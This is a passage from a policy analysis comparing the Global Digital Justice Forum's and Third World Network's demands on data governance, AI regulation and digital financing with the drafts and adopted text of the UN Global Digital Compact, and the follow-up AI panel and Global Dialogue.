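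In August 2024 the Forum accused the negotiators of "a status-quoist vision of data governance", according to IT for Change. A Bot Populi commentary on Rev 4 gives the fullest version of the objection. A common format lets data move between systems but doesn't settle who may use the data, for what purpose or at what price. In the tuberculosis example, a shared image format would save the company work without giving the hospitals better terms. The commentary also warns that pressure for compatible laws could lead African countries to copy EU privacy rules that do not suit them.

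The objection has merit, but it understates the scope of Rev 3, whose paragraph on the working group lists "fundamental principles of data governance" and benefit sharing alongside interoperability. Laws can also be compatible without being identical, because states can recognise each other's standards. Small countries may gain the most from compatible laws, because a global company can ignore the special rules of a small market more easily than those of the EU.

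### Precaution, assessments and standards for AI

The Forum's main principle for AI was the precautionary principle, taken from environmental law. Under it, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against a serious threat. For AI, this would usually mean that developers had to give evidence of safety before release, rather than regulators having to prove harm afterwards. The principle is familiar in biosafety, one of TWN's fields, but there is no evidence that TWN put it into the submission.

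The Forum also wanted compulsory assessments of risks to human rights, peace and security before and after deployment. A regulator would test the tuberculosis model on local patients before hospitals bought it, then check which cases it missed in use. Binding international standards would stop companies from avoiding these checks by moving to a laxer country. The table compares the Forum's AI demands with the clauses closest to them.

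| Forum demand | Rev 1, May 2024 | Rev 2, June 2024 | Rev 3, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution in all sectors | "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" | Same phrase | Same phrase |
| Compulsory assessments before and after deployment | Call on companies to assess human rights impacts; UN scientific panel to study risks | Same, with annual reports from the panel | Same, without the annual reports |
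| Binding common standards | Support for "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management" | Same phrase | "sharing best practices and promoting common understanding" |
| No trade rules against source-code disclosure | Nothing on source code | General commitment to transparency; nothing on source code | Same as Rev 2 |
| International public finance for AI capacity | Global fund of $100 million at launch, from voluntary contributions | Global fund, with no amount | No fund; request for "innovative financing options" |

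The gap on the first demand is smaller than it looks. A risk-based approach puts stricter duties on more dangerous systems, so a medical device gets much more scrutiny than a spell-checker. The Forum cited EU regulation as an example of precaution, and the EU's AI law is itself risk-based. If precaution were applied literally "in all sectors", it could keep a useful diagnostic tool out of clinics that have no radiologist, and people would also die because of that delay.

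The drafts differ greatly from the Forum's demands on assessments. They ask companies to assess their own products and a UN panel to study AI in general, but they give nobody the power to refuse a particular product. The Forum also wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons and a ban on "non-human control" of nuclear launches, but Rev 3 confined the whole Compact to "the non-military domain".

### Source code

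TWN's own record is strongest on source code, the instructions programmers write to make software work. In 2019 the EU proposed that the World Trade Organization (WTO) bar its members from demanding the source code of foreign-owned software. That year TWN reissued an article that quotes the proposal and objects that the United States, Japan and the EU wanted to stop countries from requiring disclosure.

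Sanya Reid Smith, a legal adviser at TWN, has argued the point in person. Digital Watch's *Trade norms on access to the source code* reports her warning that such proposals would also apply to developing countries and could hinder their right to development. Digital Watch's *How can trade rules shape the future of the digital economy?*, an account of a session held by TWN, says she also raised the consequences for taxation and financial regulation. Her remarks give TWN's own argument for a demand that the Forum later made, although they were about trade rules and not the Compact. By contrast, another SUNS article, *Pluri-talks on e-commerce takes up controversial issues* (Kanth, 2019), attributes its criticism of the WTO talks to trade envoys.

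Opponents of disclosure worry that it would help hackers, and companies want to protect trade secrets. The 2019 article quotes a possible compromise, under which a regulator could demand code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. This would probably cover an inquiry into a suspected fault, but it is less clear whether it would cover routine checks on every AI system before sale, which the Forum's assessments might require.

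The demand also needs updating for modern AI. How a model behaves depends mostly on its training data and the numerical weights it acquires in training, and a regulator would learn little about either from the code alone. Access to the model for testing would often be more useful.

### Present harms and future ones

In 2023 the Global Digital Justice Forum complained that AI risk-mapping "is guided by an unhelpful long-termism". It argued that discussion of distant risks had drawn attention away from "here-and-now damage", chiefly the concentration of power and the entrenchment of inequality.

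In 2024, TWN's magazine editors wrote that concentrating on a "hypothetical doomsday scenario" draws attention away from the "very real harms" that AI is already causing. They gave the example of a Black man in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after an algorithm misidentified him. They suggested that the heads of AI companies had a motive for signing a public warning about extinction, since action on present harms would bring regulation and expense.

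The complaint about neglect was reasonable. People who lose welfare payments or jobs because of an algorithm are easy to overlook, especially in countries with little influence over AI companies. The point about motives is weaker, since a warning that is convenient for a company may still be true, and the editors acknowledged that leading AI researchers had signed this one too. They also gave no evidence that attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other.

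The two concerns appear compatible, judging by the Forum's own demands. Precaution addresses unproven harms, and a ban on machine control of nuclear launches is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened. Independent testing before release could reveal both biased diagnoses and dangerous capabilities. The two concerns do compete to some extent for money and political time, but that is a poor reason to leave either kind of risk unexamined. Risks that seemed long-term in 2023 may also be much closer now.

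The negotiators partly addressed both concerns. Rev 1 referred to "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", and to the effects of new technology on jobs. Rev 2 added the technology's effects on the environment.

### Who pays

The Forum wanted a Digital Development Tax to pay for much of the public digital infrastructure that developing countries lack. Under it, the largest digital companies would pay a compulsory charge based on their market share, and the registries that sell domain names would pay fees. The money would go into a "democratically governed" Digital Solidarity Fund. Bot Populi credits the Secretary-General with proposing the tax as a way to close the gap in internet access.

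The Forum did not propose a rate or say who would collect the tax. The UN cannot tax companies, so states would have to agree on a treaty or pass matching laws. Market share is also an awkward basis for a tax, since a company can dominate a market that brings in very little money. Registries would probably pass the fees on to everyone who buys a domain name, including small charities.

The argument for public money is stronger than the design of the tax. Bot Populi cites 2023 figures from GSMA, the mobile industry association, showing that 5% of the world's population lived outside mobile broadband coverage, while 38% lived within it but did not use it. Private investment had built most of the networks, but many people still could not afford to use them. These figures may support subsidies for users as much as the public infrastructure the Forum wanted.

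None of the three revisions proposes a digital tax. The zero draft called for "innovative financing mechanisms" from development banks and the private sector, and the revisions kept this approach. Rev 1 and Rev 2 set a target price for basic broadband of less than 2% of average income among the poorest 40% of each country's population. Rev 3 replaced this target with a promise of prices "accessible to the widest section of the population". It also removed Rev 2's call for "adequate, sufficient and predictable" means of implementation, and referred instead to "partnerships" that would provide the "required" means.

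That August the Forum criticised Rev 3 for "silence on development financing stimulus", as IT for Change records. The word "silence" is a little unfair, because the negotiators called for more development assistance for digital projects and aimed for a 50% increase in financing for development data. But they gave no sum for infrastructure and did not say who had to pay.

The Global Digital Justice Forum had asked in May for two other things that cost governments less. The first was policy space, meaning freedom to protect "fledgling digital industries" from foreign competition. This responded to Rev 1's promise of a "non-discriminatory digital environment for all", which a trading partner might cite against such protection. In Rev 2 the negotiators tied the promise to helping small and medium-sized businesses compete, but did not add the exception the Forum wanted. Protection can help a new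 industry grow, though it can also leave consumers paying more to a well-connected local company.

The second demand was for technology transfer under flexible intellectual property rules, so that local firms could learn to build the technology themselves. Rev 1, Rev 2 and Rev 3 all provide for transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner free to refuse. Looser rules would give developing countries more bargaining power, but a patent exemption would not give firms the know-how to train a model, and companies could respond by keeping more of their knowledge secret.

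Computing power, or compute, is harder to transfer because it is expensive. In Rev 3 the negotiators promised cooperation on "affordable compute resources", but they had dropped the global fund and gave no money for them. Bot Populi proposed a public research institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with its own computers for building AI models. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Forum was asking for "a global facility for public compute". A shared facility would suit small countries that could never use the full capacity of their own data centre, but its members would have to keep paying for new chips and agree on whose projects came first.

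## The adopted text and the response to it

TWN covered the adoption of the Pact for the Future in three SUNS articles by Kanaga Raja, all filed from Penang. Two appeared in the issue of 24 September 2024. One reports on the adoption itself and covers development finance, trade, poverty, climate and the environment, and the other covers reform of the international financial institutions. The third, in the issue of 26 September, covers human rights and reform of the Security Council and other parts of the UN. TWN then reprinted all three in *Third World Economics*, beginning with *World leaders adopt landmark Pact for the future* (2024).

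The articles consist mostly of long quotations from the Pact. The Pact's 56 actions fall under five headings, including science, technology and digital cooperation, but Raja wrote only about sustainable development and global governance. The articles mention the Compact as one of the Pact's annexes and in a quotation from Guterres, who called the agreements "a step-change towards more effective, inclusive, networked multilateralism". Raja does not quote or describe any of the Compact's provisions.

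The selection shows what TWN thought its readers would care about. In the second paragraph of the first article, Raja reports that states reaffirmed "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration under which all countries share a duty but richer ones carry more of it. Giving such prominence to one clause of a 56-page document fits TWN's work on the climate talks. The Forum applied the same principle to AI two years later.

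In the article of 26 September, Raja also lists, without comment, six aims for the multilateral system as a whole. The list includes a pledge to reaffirm "the intergovernmental character of the United Nations", which sounds like the Forum's position on who should make digital rules, but the same sentence also promises "meaningful participation of relevant stakeholders". Raja calls the Pact "pivotal" and TWN's headline calls it "landmark", but the articles contain no verdict on the Compact itself.

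### What states agreed

The table compares the main demands with the Compact as the United Nations published it. The ratings are editorial and do not come from TWN or the Forum. "Partly met" means that states acknowledged the point or took a voluntary step towards it.

| Demand | Closest provision in the adopted Compact | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Different roles for governments and companies | Eleventh principle and paragraph 27: multistakeholder cooperation, with each group in its "respective roles and responsibilities" | Partly met |
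| New intergovernmental mechanism for digital policy | Paragraph 27: reaffirms the WSIS outcomes, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation" | Absent |
| Freedom for states to write their own data laws | Paragraph 46: data to flow "with trust", respecting "applicable legal frameworks" | Partly met |
| Benefit sharing and community rights over data | Paragraph 39(c): consent for "individuals and groups"; paragraph 48: a working group may consider benefit sharing | Partly met |
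| Compulsory assessments of AI systems | Paragraph 25(a): call on companies to assess human rights impacts; paragraph 55(d): promotion of "robust human oversight" | Partly met |
| No trade rules against source-code disclosure | None | Absent |
| Action against corporate concentration | Sixth principle: inclusion "requires tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power" | Partly met |
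| Public finance through a digital tax | Paragraphs 63 and 67: voluntary financing options and invitations to make pledges | Absent |

Some of these ratings are generous. A strict reader could mark the demand for AI assessments as absent, because companies are free to ignore the call. States also chose a "risk-based approach" to AI in paragraph 50 and did not mention the precautionary principle. On source code, states promised only to develop open-source software, which does not help a regulator inspect a company's closed software.

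The wording on roles allows both camps to claim success. A government that wants final authority can point to "respective roles", while a company can point to the next sentence of the eleventh principle, "Our cooperation will be multi-stakeholder". States did not define the roles in either sentence. They also included a reference to the enhanced cooperation promised in Tunis, but assigned nobody to carry it out.

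Paragraph 46 also balances two positions. A country that requires hospitals to store records at home could defend its law as an applicable legal framework, and a trading partner could reply that states had promised to find ways to let data flow. In paragraph 47, states agreed only to consult on their different approaches by 2030, so the Compact lacks the binding regime the Forum wanted. The phrase "data sovereignty" does not appear in the text, though in paragraph 53 states support "locally generated data" for the development of countries and communities.

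The biggest surprise in the Forum's favour is the sixth principle, in which states accepted that market power stands in the way of a fair digital economy. That is close to the centre of the Forum's case. But states did almost nothing about market power, and the nearest of the ten commitments under the digital economy objective is a promise to help small and medium-sized businesses compete. In paragraph 32(b), states ask technology companies to help write the frameworks that would hold them accountable.

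The final wording on financing was slightly weaker than in Rev 3. The request for "innovative financing options" for AI became one for "innovative voluntary financing options", though states asked the Secretary-General to take account of an expert proposal for a global AI fund. They sought more investment, "particularly" from the private sector and philanthropy. The 50% target in the data section is for the amount of data available to monitor the Sustainable Development Goals, not for funding.

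### The working group on data governance

States left several of the hardest questions about data to the CSTD working group, which has 27 state and 27 non-state members. Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* lists the non-state members as eight from business, eight from civil society, seven from academia and four from the technical community. The group can make recommendations, but only the General Assembly can act on them.

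This is close to the arrangement that TWN and the other signatories of the 2021 letter opposed. Business members sit alongside governments on a body that drafts policy proposals, and because the group works by consensus, one objection can keep a proposal from going forward as the group's agreed view. However, the letter was about a different body, and TWN has no statement on record about this one. Civil society received as many seats as business.

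The group divided its work into four tracks, on principles, interoperability, benefit sharing and data flows, each led by a government member and a non-government member. Brazil and Nick Ashton-Hart, a business member, lead the track on benefit sharing. The first summary of submissions on benefit sharing, based on 23 contributions, recommended a broad view of benefits that included social, cultural and environmental ones. That view could help communities whose main interest isn't money, but it could also let a company count a free app as a country's share of the benefits.

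The first disputes were about how much the group should try to do. The United States opposed a reference to the Sustainable Development Goals in the terms of reference. It argued that states should govern data at the national level, consistent with their sovereignty, and that the group should share information and build skills rather than work on universal principles. The Forum also appeals to sovereignty over data, but it wants shared binding rules to protect that sovereignty. As the American argument shows, a government can easily make the same appeal to avoid having any rules.

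The United States also wanted to require consensus for every published summary of disagreement. The group rejected this, and its chair can now record unresolved differences, including who disagreed, in a note. The note protects minority views but is of little use to a country that needed a decision.

The working group has moved more slowly than planned. Its sixth meeting was due in April 2026 but took place in June, when UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026) listed a zero draft of the progress report for discussion. The group scheduled an eighth meeting for 4 and 5 November (UNCTAD, 2026). In *Report of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development*, Zhang (2026) told the UN's Economic and Social Council that the Commission would consider the report in April 2027. The report would then go to the General Assembly's 81st session,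 which ends in September 2027. The group can therefore still meet the Compact's deadline, but with little time to spare.

Some of the advice the group has received is close to the Forum's thinking. In a 2026 brief for the group, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data warns that "uniform rules for data flows could deepen existing inequalities". It recommends settling licensing and benefit sharing before data is used to train AI, because information is difficult or impossible to remove from a trained model. It also wants data trusts and cooperatives to negotiate for communities, which would begin to fill a gap in the Forum's proposals. In the chest X-ray example, a trust could set terms on behalf of patients before the hospitals released any images, though it would still need a law to stop the health ministry from bypassing it.

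### The AI panel and the Global Dialogue

In paragraph 56 of the Compact, states committed to creating a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a dialogue to discuss AI policy. The General Assembly settled the details without a vote on 26 August 2025 (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025).

The panel has 40 members from all UN regions, who serve in a personal capacity. CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the panel launched a preliminary report in New York on 1 July 2026. The United Nations says regular assessments and shorter thematic briefs will follow. The panel can tell governments what the evidence suggests about a type of AI system, but it cannot inspect a company's model or keep it off the market. Its main value to developing countries is probably that they get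 an independent assessment without paying for one or relying on a company's account.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026), is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to hold open discussions. It cannot adopt rules, so any influence it has will come from persuading governments that can.

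The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The co-chairs recorded calls for investment in computing power, data and skills, and stressed that developing countries need to be able to build and govern AI as well as use it. A second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

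The Compact's limit to non-military uses also applies to both bodies, according to a late draft of the 2025 resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025).

### TWN's article of July 2026

On the day the Dialogue opened, TWN published an article by Lean Ka-Min about a joint statement by the Forum and the Global South Alliance, another civil society network. By then the Forum described itself as a coalition of 45 organisations, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). The article is the closest TWN's coverage has come to assessing what followed from the Compact, although it never names the Compact. Lean attributes the statement's demands to the two coalitions throughout and does not say whether TWN belongs to either, so the statement is evidence of the Forum's position but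 not of TWN's.

The coalitions proposed a public computing power plan in which a central hub would coordinate a network of research centres that scientists from developing countries could use. They asked that rules on cross-border data flows recognise "development sovereignty" and that communities control how others reuse their non-personal data. They wanted states to adopt a proposed UN treaty on the human rights responsibilities of transnational companies and to include AI risks in it. They also called for a moratorium on selling or using high-risk systems, including remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons.

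The Dialogue could not deliver any of this. It has no budget for computers, and autonomous weapons are largely outside its remit. Governments are the main buyers of spyware, so a moratorium would need many of them to agree to give up tools they use. The co-chairs did pick up the concern about computing power, but CADE's account of their summary mentions neither the moratorium nor the treaty. The Global Digital Justice Forum also made requests that were easier to meet. In its written submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), it asked the Dialogue to examine public incentives, data licensing and community-led stewardship.

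The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities would be harder to apply to AI than to climate change. A country's past emissions give at least a rough measure of its responsibility for warming, but AI has no agreed equivalent. China is particularly hard to place because it negotiates alongside the developing countries of the G77, yet the coalitions name its companies among those that dominate the industry. The coalitions do not say whether China should pay into a global compute facility or receive support from one.

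TWN's article does not include that criticism of Chinese companies. The full statement, published by the African digital policy organisation CIPESA (2026), says that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations dominate global AI systems". Lean quotes the sentence before this one and several passages after it.

Lean also compares the two governments, and the article attributes the comparison to no one else, so the words are TWN's own. Lean writes that the United States "is pursuing deregulation" to keep its competitive edge and "preserve its dominance in the sector", while the Chinese government "has outlined a vision of global collaboration on AI" that would bring equal rights and shared benefits. This attributes motives to the United States but reports only China's stated aims. Lean does not endorse the Chinese vision, or say that it is sincere or that China is acting on it.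 But someone who read only this article would wrongly think that the coalitions' complaint was about American companies.

Lean supports the comparison with a figure from RAND, an American think tank. US models received about 93% of visits to the websites of the main language-model platforms in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6%. This is better evidence of which websites people visit than of which models they depend on, because anyone can download an open Chinese model and run it on their own computers without adding to the count. The figure was also eleven months old when TWN published it.

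### How others judged the result

States kept most of the Rev 3 wording that IT for Change had criticised on the Forum's behalf, so the criticism also applies to the adopted text. The sixth principle is some evidence against ETC Group's charge of corporate capture, since companies in full control of the text would be unlikely to have wanted states to promise action on their market power, although the companies lost nothing by that promise.

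More favourable assessments tend to focus on the new institutions. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data (2025) calls the Compact the first comprehensive global framework for digital cooperation and AI governance. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, describe the resolution on the panel and the Dialogue as a "timely and substantive step", partly because consensus had become so difficult at the UN. Guterres also praised the agreements, but he had proposed the Compact himself. States did create something new, but there is little sign so far that it has changed how companies treat data and AI.

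The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) is closer to the Forum on substance. It describes AI as "first and foremost a development issue" and warns that countries could become dependent on foreign systems trained on their own national data. Like the Forum, the South Centre wants benefit sharing, and it objects to a few large economies deciding how to govern AI. But it made this case at the Dialogue as a contribution to the UN's work, which suggests it found the venue worth using.

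One practical argument for doing so is that most rival arrangements choose their own members, as Schoemaker (2026) points out in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*. For example, China led 29 members in founding a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, and the United States runs a separate effort on AI supply chains. A country with nothing to offer in return may get into such groups only on terms set by others, but it has a seat at the UN by right. Schoemaker works for the UN's university and has some interest in the conclusion, but the G77 seems to agree. Its speaker that July, from Uruguay, said that the next divide would be about "access to the capacity to shape technology".

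Schoemaker also points out that a seat is less useful to a government that cannot afford to send anyone to fill it. The UN's main answer to that problem, a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, was still a proposal in September 2026. If fully funded, it would be thirty times the size of the fund in Rev 1.

States will next consider the Compact as a whole at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. Before then, two ambassadors, one from a developed and one from a developing country, are to lead talks on how the review will work. Schoemaker wants it to cover the rival arrangements too, because a review limited to the Compact's own paragraphs could be accurate and still miss most of the decisions about AI. The Forum would also need a broad review to reopen its demands for a digital tax and an intergovernmental mechanism, because states left both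 out of the text.
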